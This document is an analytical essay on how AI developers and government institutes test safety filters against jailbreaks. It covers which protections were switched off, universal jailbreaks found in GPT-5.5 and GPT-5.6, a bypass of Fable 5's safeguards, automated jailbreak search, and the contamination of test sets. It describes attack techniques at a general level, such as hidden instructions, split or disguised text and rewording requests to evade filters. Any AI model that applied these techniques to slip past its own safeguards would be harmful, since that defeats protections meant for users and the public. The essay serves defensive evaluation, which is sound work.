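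Researchers normally use "base model" for a language model before any fine-tuning, but Anthropic seems to mean a version without the filters. If that version still has its trained refusals, testers need jailbreaks to get past them. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals, should answer a plain request, so testers have little reason to search for jailbreaks on it. Anthropic says helpful-only versions can also be used to measure what the model can do and to score harmful answers more precisely. A tester who has seen the model's full answer can tell whether a jailbreak got the same answer from the guarded version or only a vague answer.

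The institutes found weaknesses before and after release. Testers could mislead early classifiers with hidden instructions, or get harmful text past them by disguising it or breaking it up. Anthropic says it patched the hidden-instruction problem and improved detection of disguised and broken-up text. The testers also found universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for many forbidden requests. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness.

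The testers also built a program that automatically improves attacks, and it turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. A combined search would work similarly, since it also starts from a partial success. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the weak jailbreak came from an unguarded version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) came out on the same day. From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI provided helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. Testers could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for harmful content. OpenAI disabled the system that bans accounts, and it switched off some protections so that testers could examine parts of the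 system separately. With a prompt filter off, for example, a tester can see whether the other layers stop a request.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, fixing how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers further. Some of the problems were in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI says that testing the whole product was especially useful for finding these. Testing each filter separately could easily have missed them, because each filter might work well on the material that reached it.

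CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was closer to conventional computer security. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an attack on the AI agent itself, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The case shows how one protection can make a weakness elsewhere in the system look harmless, though it did not involve switching filters off.

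OpenAI emphasises that real attackers would not have UK AISI's access. By the end of the work, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that in ordinary use, those flags would probably get the attacker's account banned before the attack was ready. This assumes that the attacker has to search for the attack on the guarded service. Someone who could do most of the search on an unguarded version would set off far fewer flags, although few outsiders have access to one for a closed model.

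The government testers have published much less. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and safeguard details. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements. The institute and NIST both refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

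### Which safeguards were on in later tests

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describe several outside tests, but they are not equally clear about which protections were on.

| Model | Tester | Protections during the test | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a non-profit research group | Biology content filters off, trained refusals still present | Measure biological capabilities |
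| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | One version close to the released model, one with fewer refusals | Measure biological and cyber capabilities |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | One version close to the released model, one with fewer refusals | Measure cyber capabilities |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Not stated | Test cyber safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations | Same behaviour as the product, with extra information for testers | Test cyber and biology safeguards |
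| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Not stated, but with extra information for testers | Test cyber safeguards |

The first three tests removed protections to measure the model's abilities, not to search for jailbreaks. SecureBio did not systematically test whether jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards. GPT-5.5's frequent refusals limited SecureBio's analysis of one set of tasks, even with the content filters off. In CAISI's cyber work, whenever the release version refused, CAISI switched to the version that refused less often.

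In its safeguard test of GPT-5.5, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. Developing the jailbreak took six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

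OpenAI's card doesn't say whether the institute began on an unguarded version of GPT-5.5 or saw the classifiers' output. Either could have shortened the work, so the six hours may underestimate the time an outsider would need. The card also doesn't say how many requests OpenAI supplied.

The same card says that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak confirmed in separate tests by other outside red-teamers, but OpenAI had already seen those attacks. UK AISI did not finish checking whether the final version would stop the institute's own attack, and a further search might have found other attacks.

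OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.5 gave results more like those Xin and colleagues found for language models, where good filters stopped most ready-made jailbreaks. Persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but OpenAI says its safety classifier identified the most serious of these jailbreaks. The system card doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a survival rate.

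For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its private testers a version that behaved like the product but showed them the classifiers' labels and the monitor's reasoning as they worked. Testers kept the filter on but got much better feedback from it than an outside attacker would. OpenAI says it addressed everything these testers found before release.

UK AISI received similar information and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and they did not appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked on fixes for the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI published this result even though it is unflattering, which makes it more credible than the general praise for cooperation in the companies' posts.

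OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or about 80 years. It tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in the family, were:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
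| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before extra fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after extra fixes | 0% |

With the jailbreak, the model solved 83.0% of tasks with blocking off and 10.0% with it on, a drop of roughly seven-eighths. The first row shows that the model solved just as many tasks without the jailbreak, presumably also with blocking off, so there was apparently no refusal for the jailbreak to overcome. The 83.0% therefore mainly shows that the jailbreak did not damage the model's work, and it would be misleading to treat the remaining 12% (10.0 divided by 83.0) as a survival rate.

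These figures come from testing one finished jailbreak under different conditions, so they don't compare two kinds of search. OpenAI doesn't say whether blocking was on while the program searched for the jailbreak. The final 0% applies to an attack that OpenAI had already studied when it made the fixes, so it is consistent with UK AISI finding new ones.

Researchers could in principle use GPT-5.6's safeguards to test whether prompts found without a filter work better against safeguards that share parts with the model than against separate ones. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models have activation classifiers, which track the model's internal activity and pause an answer that looks likely to become harmful. A separate AI monitor then reads the text. For biology, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make them less likely to fail on the same prompts. It would help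 to know how often jailbreaks found on the model alone get past each layer, but for its difficult test cases OpenAI gives only the monitoring system's overall detection rates, which were 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests of Astra, its next major model, without the external filters used in production. The model kept its trained refusals. The card notes that these tests measure only one layer of protection. In production, OpenAI also uses classifiers and later checks for misuse.

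One of these tests used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to jailbreak GPT models. Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts were designed to beat the earlier models. A new model may do better just because nobody chose the prompts for their success against it, which is the same selection problem as in transfer studies of image generators. A second test partly avoids this problem because its attackers could adjust their approach to Astra's answers, and Astra improved there too.

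OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mentions external jailbreak tests but does not specify which safeguards were on. It also says OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

### One model released with two levels of protection

Developers may also release a less guarded version to selected users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was only for a small number of trusted organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for approved security researchers, but says it still monitors their use of GPT-5.6 and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

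In principle, someone with access to Mythos 5 could search for jailbreak prompts there and then try them on Fable 5. This would be close to searching with the filter off, although Mythos 5 still has some safeguards. It might not work well, because Fable 5 relies heavily on separate classifiers, and prompts tuned to a model alone often fail against classifiers. Neither company reports that anyone has done this.

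Researchers at Amazon found the best-known bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompting led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic's two posts about the episode describe a technique for prompting Fable 5 and don't connect it with Mythos 5. The earlier post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes the technique as essentially a request to do ordinary work on a piece of software. If so, the researchers had no obvious need for a less guarded version to find the technique.

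Anthropic also disputes how serious the bypass was. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says the bypass only let through requests within this margin and gave no access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

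The safety margin makes failures harder to count. Suppose a tester gets 50 blocked requests past a filter, and 45 of them are routine tasks that the filter blocks only as a precaution. The tester has found 50 jailbreaks if every answer to a blocked request counts, but only five if the answer must be harmful. Two honest testers could therefore report very different failure rates for the same filter, and a developer has a reason to prefer the lower one.

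Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. A tester has to record which model answered, or they could mistake a harmless reply from Opus 4.8 for a failed attack on Fable 5 itself.

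The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't indicate how well the classifier would block an adaptive attack, which can succeed far more often, as Nasr and colleagues found with other defences. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong, but Anthropic's post gives no test results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also takes its description of the repair from Anthropic.

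Before release, the US government, UK AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak. An outside hacker had claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real one. The testing didn't prevent the narrower Amazon bypass, which is not surprising if testers were concentrating on universal attacks.

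### Testers who did not know a filter was running

Testers don't always know which protections are on. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that recognises conversations about building such weapons. Anthropic was running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic when it flagged deliberately worrying prompts from a routine test by some of the company's own red-teamers, who had not heard about it.

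Anthropic presents this as a success for the classifier. The test was fair in that the red-teamers who wrote the prompts had no stake in making the classifier look good. But they weren't trying to get past it either, so the result shows only that it can recognise some suspicious prompts that nobody had adapted to it. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red-teamers used or what share the classifier caught.

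In an earlier test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, so the test checked for false alarms on only about a quarter of the set. In real use, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

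The story also shows how easily a tester could misread a result. This classifier seems only to have flagged conversations for review, so it probably did not affect Claude's answers. If it had blocked answers, the red-teamers, believing they were testing the model alone, might have credited the model's training with refusals caused by the filter. Testers could also make the opposite mistake if a protection they believe is on is missing or wrongly configured.

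### Missing comparisons and missing cases

None of these accounts compares searches with the filter off and on. Anthropic says deeper access lets testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, and OpenAI says it made UK AISI's work more efficient. Both claims are plausible, but neither company says how many jailbreaks the testers found, or how quickly, with and without that access.

Even if the companies had published such totals, it would be hard to tell how much the unguarded versions contributed, because the same testers also had classifier scores or labels, design documents, months of practice and regular meetings with the developers. An expert with all of that might do nearly as well without ever switching a filter off. A record of whether each successful attack began on an unguarded or a guarded version would help, and the developers or the institutes may well have one.

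These accounts also come mostly from the developers and testers themselves. The companies whose products UK AISI tested publish most of its findings and decide how much detail to include. They have good security reasons for leaving out the attacks themselves, but those reasons don't apply to the number of attempts or the settings used.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a prompt from internal debugging later turning up as a public jailbreak. The Amazon bypass doesn't qualify because the researchers were outsiders prompting a released product, and neither do Chin and colleagues' jailbreaks, which they published on purpose.

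The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. To confirm one, someone would need an internal log showing the prompt, its date and the protections then active, and a later public copy of the prompt. Developers rarely publish such logs, and a person who posts a jailbreak online may not know where it came from. Two people can also come up with the same short phrase independently, so matching wording would be convincing only for a long or very odd prompt, such as the gibberish that P4D produces.

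Collections of jailbreak prompts that could leak certainly exist. OpenAI must have kept its old jailbreaks, since it tried them on Astra, and Anthropic shared its documented weaknesses with the two government institutes. These prompts may not have come from unprotected versions, and neither company reports that any have leaked.

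## What a safety test shows, given which protections were on

Several results in the system cards are hard to interpret because the companies don't state which protections were on. A tester can search for jailbreak prompts with the safety mechanism off or on, then try those prompts with it off or on. Each of the four combinations supports a different conclusion and can be misread in a different way.

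| Search phase | Test phase | Conclusion it supports | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | How often the model produces forbidden output without the mechanism | Treating this as the failure rate of the released system |
| Off | On | The guarded version fails on at least this share of items | Assuming that the mechanism would also stop a search designed to beat it |
| On | On | The guarded version fails on at least this share of items | Assuming that no jailbreak exists where the search found none |
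| On | Off | Whether the jailbreaks also work without the mechanism, and what the unblocked answers contain | Discarding jailbreaks that fail here but work on the released system |

Testing only the unguarded version can overstate the risk of the deployed system, because most users never get that version. Measuring the overstatement requires a good search for jailbreaks in the guarded version. In Xin and colleagues' experiment with TAP, retesting the filter-off prompts with the filter on suggested that the unguarded model's 97.6% attack success rate was more than three times too high for the guarded version. A search with the filter on showed that it was at most about nine percentage points too high.

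Both kinds of test on the guarded version give a minimum, as these two definitions show:

true failure rate = share of items for which at least one possible prompt works

measured failure rate = share of items for which at least one prompt the tester tried works

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the measured rate can't exceed the true one if the scoring is correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a checklist for testing the defences of image classifiers, calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Its example is a system that fails once in a billion random tries. A million random tries would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searching for it deliberately may find it.

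Ordinary statistics don't remove this problem. If a search fails on all 100 test items, the usual 95% confidence limit puts that search's success rate on similar items below about 3%, but a different search might succeed on half of the items. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) gives the same warning about image classifiers whose defences obfuscate the gradient.

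Scoring errors can push the measured rate the other way. An automated search keeps whatever its judge scores highly, including outputs that the judge wrongly counts as forbidden. The longer the search runs, the more of these mistakes it can find. A different judge in the test phase, or a human check like Chin and colleagues', would remove many of these errors.

Testing jailbreaks with the safety mechanism off is useful mainly for reading the model's full answers. It is a poor way to decide which jailbreaks matter, because about half of those that got past Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) failed on Stable Diffusion without SLD.

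### When the search with less access finds more

One way to detect a bad search, from Carlini and colleagues' checklist, is to compare white-box attacks, which use complete knowledge of the defended model, with black-box attacks, which don't. White-box attacks should do at least as well, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If they do worse, the defence is often obfuscating the gradient, and a better white-box attack probably exists.

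A search with the filter on has access to the whole guarded version, so in principle it could find every jailbreak that a search with the filter off finds. When it finds fewer, as it usually did in Chin and colleagues' experiment, its failure rate is not a fair measure of the filter.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to look at the items on which only the less informed attack succeeded and find out what they have in common. This matters even when the filter-on search succeeds on more items overall. If it succeeds on 80 items and the filter-off search succeeds on 40, including 15 that the filter-on search missed, the filter-on search still has a problem.

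They also recommend attacking a similar model that has no defence. An attack that fails there is probably broken or too weak, so its failure against the defended model isn't evidence that the defence works. When the defence is added to an existing model, they suggest developing attacks on the original model and then trying them on the defended one. Searching with the filter off therefore checks that the search method works and supplies prompts for the test phase.

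The absence of a warning sign proves little. If both searches are weak, their results could agree and still be far too low. Carlini and colleagues caution that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their list. They wrote the list mainly for attacks that make small changes to a picture, whereas a prompt can change completely and still ask for the same thing.

### A procedure for testing

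A developer usually can't tell in advance whether searching with the filter on or off will find more jailbreak prompts. Filter-off search did better in Chin and colleagues' image experiment, but filter-on search did better in Xin and colleagues' language experiment. The safest course is to run both, using the same test items and search method.

The two searches should have equal budgets. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether one found more because of the filter setting or because it ran for longer. Budgets should be measured in computing time for a program such as P4D, attempts for TAP, and working hours for human experts. Equal budgets can still be too small. To check, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. They see few realistic cases in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

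The tester then pools the prompts from both searches and counts an item as a failure if any prompt for it works. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of item-by-item count over reporting only the best single attack, because different attacks may succeed on different items. The pooled rate has to lie within these limits:

higher of the two rates ≤ pooled rate ≤ sum of the two rates (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

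In the teapot example, the filter-off search found jailbreaks for six of the 20 scenes and the filter-on search for four. The pooled failure rate is between 30% and 50%, depending on how many scenes overlap. For P4D's fixed-length variant on SLD-MAX, the two searches found 90 and 57 jailbreaks for 204 original prompts, before correction for false alarms, so the pooled rate could be from 44% to 72%. Chin and colleagues published only totals, so the exact rate is unknown.

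Next, the tester runs every pooled prompt on the exact version that users will get, with the same filter thresholds, standing instructions to the model and limits on repeated attempts. This step is necessary even if the search was done with the filter on, because developers often adjust the safeguards between the search and the release. A configuration mistake can also spoil the test, as happened with the version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI gave UK AISI.

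Some models need several such tests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that companies assess safeguards for each major way they offer a model, since safeguards may differ between customer groups and platforms. A result for a general-release version wouldn't apply to a version offered to approved researchers with fewer safeguards, even though the underlying model is the same.

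The developer should report results both with and without the model's protections. If a model fails on 90% of items without its filter and 5% with it, almost all of its safety depends on the filter, so a configuration error or a stolen copy of the model would be serious. If another model fails on 8% without the filter and 5% with it, its final score is the same, but losing the filter would matter much less. GovAI similarly asks companies to report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.

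A report on a safety test should give the failure rate for each search, the share of prompts found with the filter off that still work with it on, and the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks.

A safety test report should also explain what counts as a failure. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) reports 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time by a yes-or-no count, but the score was 52.7% on a scale that also gave weight to partly harmful answers. The second figure isn't a share of successful attacks, so it doesn't mean the models failed more than twice as often. A reader who saw only one figure could easily be misled.

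Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also estimated which layer of protection was weakest. Techniques aimed at keyword filters on the prompt scored 13%, while those aimed at checks on the output scored 72% to 79%. Because the researchers worked from outside the system, they had to infer which layer each technique got past.

The developer should repeat the test after every change to the safeguards. Rerunning the old prompts is quick and shows whether a known weakness has come back, but not whether the change introduced a new one or whether a slightly different prompt still gets through. Searching for new prompts is a better way to find these problems but takes far more work, so a developer might rerun only the old prompts after a small adjustment and also search for new ones after changes that could affect many kinds of request.

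### Testing a filter on prompts it has learned

Jailbreak prompts found in a search are useful for training a filter, but they are then a poor test of it. If the owner of the teapot generator trained the checker on the jailbreaks from both searches, the checker might block them all. That result would show that it had learned those pictures, but it might still miss a teapot in a new scene.

This problem, contamination, can be hard to notice when only part of the test set overlaps with the training data:

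measured block rate = s × (block rate on seen prompts) + (1 − s) × (block rate on new prompts)

A filter's test score depends on the share of test prompts that it saw in training. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the prompts it has seen and 60% of new ones. If 80% of the test prompts were in its training data, it scores about 91%. An attacker with a new prompt would get through 40% of the time, more than four times the 9% failure rate in the test.

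One remedy is to set some prompts aside for testing before training the filter, but choosing them at random isn't enough if the collection contains near-copies. If 80% of the prompts go into training and a test prompt has one near-copy, there is an 80% chance that the filter trained on that copy. With two near-copies, the chance that it trained on at least one rises to 96%.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests, contains many near-copies. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 45% of its requests were nearly identical to another in the set at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, another popular collection, had much less duplication. Its duplication rate at the looser threshold was 16%, still more than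 four times the rate in a matching sample of mathematics problems.

Prompts from an automated search are likely to have the same problem, because one search can produce many variations on a single success. A developer should therefore keep all prompts that came from the same original request together, either in training or in the test. Reserving one search method only for testing would also help. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence trained against one attack can become too closely fitted to it, so testing with that attack will probably overstate the defence's strength.

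A test set can become contaminated even if no filter trains on it. A developer might build 20 versions of a filter, test each on the same 100 reserved prompts and release the one with the highest score. If every version really blocks 80% of such prompts, luck alone will typically move each score about four points up or down. The best of the 20 would score about 87% on average if their errors were independent. In practice, versions of one filter share many errors, so the effect is smaller. The developer can avoid it by keeping a final set that nobody uses until the release decision, then replacing that set with prompts from a new search for the next release.

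Golchin and Wetter also found that the test requests in AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on openly harmful words and phrases, which somebody trying to get past a filter would probably avoid. The researchers had a language model remove this wording from the requests but keep their purpose and details. They then tried both versions on ten language models and counted an answer as a success only if another model judged it both unsafe and practical. The table shows the average share of requests that succeeded.

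| Collection | Original wording | Openly harmful wording removed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The rewriting method was designed without using StrongREJECT, so the result on StrongREJECT suggests that the effect isn't limited to the original collections. Models that seemed safe by the usual tests, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, did badly once the wording changed.

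The same pattern would appear if the models had learned to react to certain words without having seen these particular collections, so these results don't prove that they had memorised the original requests. Rewriting a request can also change what it asks for, and a language-model judge may miss the change. Still, the differences are large enough to show that a low failure rate on the original requests is weak evidence of safety. *DecipherGuard* reports that LlamaGuard caught fewer jailbreaks than plain unsafe prompts, and something similar may explain that result.

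Outside testers have a particular reason to worry about contamination, since a model trained on their prompts will do better the next time they use them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, bars signatories from training their models on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' test runs without express permission. Signatories may still use the results to reduce risk. The rule doesn't specify whether a separate filter counts as one of "their models".

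### Keeping and publishing the prompts

A developer should treat a jailbreak that still works much like an unpatched software vulnerability and limit who can read it. The prompt is weak evidence without a record of how the tester found it. That record should include the date, the exact version of the system, which protections were on in each phase, the number of attempts and the outcome of each, and whether anyone has used the prompt for training. With such records, a developer could calculate survival rates and check whether a jailbreak that appears online came from its own tests.

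The people who train the filter need some of the prompts, but they shouldn't have the ones reserved for grading it. A separate team or an outside tester could hold those, and an outside tester would have less reason to want a good score. Either arrangement gives more people working jailbreaks, which increases the risk of a leak.

Old jailbreak prompts are worth keeping after a weakness is fixed, because it may return in a later version. If prompts stop working, the record should show whether the developer trained on them, because only prompts that weren't used in training give any evidence of wider improvement.

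Publishing the prompts lets other developers fix the same weakness and compare their defences on the same test, and lets other researchers check the original result. Carlini and colleagues strongly recommend that people who propose a defence release its code and trained model, since even careful tests can have subtle flaws. They mention that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing them. The recommendation concerns defences, but unpublished attack prompts can delay a recheck in the same way.

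One objection to publishing the prompts is that, even if the original developer has repaired its system, they may still work on others, as many of Chin and colleagues' jailbreaks did. Open models are a harder case because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju defend disclosing their own techniques on the grounds that these follow publicly described patterns and that disclosing weaknesses has historically improved security. This defence is reasonable for familiar techniques but much weaker for a new universal jailbreak that gets help with biological weapons.

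However, keeping a prompt secret doesn't remove the weakness. A long-standing principle in computer security is that a defence should remain safe even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some information secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by using the system. A jailbreak meets neither condition, because the developer can't swap it for a new one and anyone who searches the system may find it. Secrecy therefore only gives the developer time to fix the weakness.

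Publishing the prompts also contaminates future tests, because developers can then train on them, deliberately or by collecting text from the web. A researcher could publish half of a collection and keep the other half to check whether filters have improved in general or only on the published prompts. Researchers can publish the number of attempts, the failure rates and the protections in use before a weakness is fixed, because these details give an attacker little help. For most weaknesses, they could publish the prompts once the affected developers have had time to act.

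Signatories to the European Commission's code can delay or block publication of independent evaluators' findings about their released models for at most 30 business days after learning of those findings. They can extend this only if exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. A company could easily make that argument about a jailbreak that still works, and the provision sets no final deadline for such cases. It also doesn't require evaluators to publish.

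Signatories must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation in their report on each model to the EU's AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the same code. The AI Office can ask for more. If an evaluation was a search for jailbreaks, some of those samples may be working prompts, so the AI Office will need to protect them too.

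### What official guidance asks for

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. Developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. They then describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that third parties either collect the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

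The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a summary that introduces a fuller paper and a template, allows developers to red-team all the safeguards together or test individual components. It doesn't recommend trying prompts from one kind of test in the other, or giving the two equal budgets. It also accepts tests on existing datasets as one form of evidence, but their results may be misleading if the safeguards were trained on those datasets or react mainly to their wording. The fuller paper and template may go further on these points.

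The European code is more specific about which versions evaluators get. After a release, companies that sign it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. A model is exempt if the company considers it at least as safe as one that has already qualified as a safe reference. Teams that evaluate a model before its release should also get the least protected version where appropriate. The code's chairs wrote, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to these obligations.

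The code also requires companies to test their safeguards against attacks, including jailbreaking, to the extent that they rely on those safeguards when deciding to accept a risk. Their reports must compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This is close to reporting results with and without safeguards, but the comparison covers the overall risk and need not count successful prompts.

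None of these provisions requires anyone to take prompts found on one version and try them on the other. A company could meet them all while measuring dangerous abilities on the unprotected model and searching for jailbreaks only on the protected one. If the safeguards hindered that search, the company would report too low a failure rate. Under the code, a company should include a safety margin that allows for people getting round the safeguards, but the company decides how large it is.

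It also doesn't require a company to retest after every change. A company must update its report when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full reassessment before releasing the changed version. A filter adjustment that the company considers minor might not trigger the rule, even though only a new search could show whether the adjustment let more jailbreaks through.
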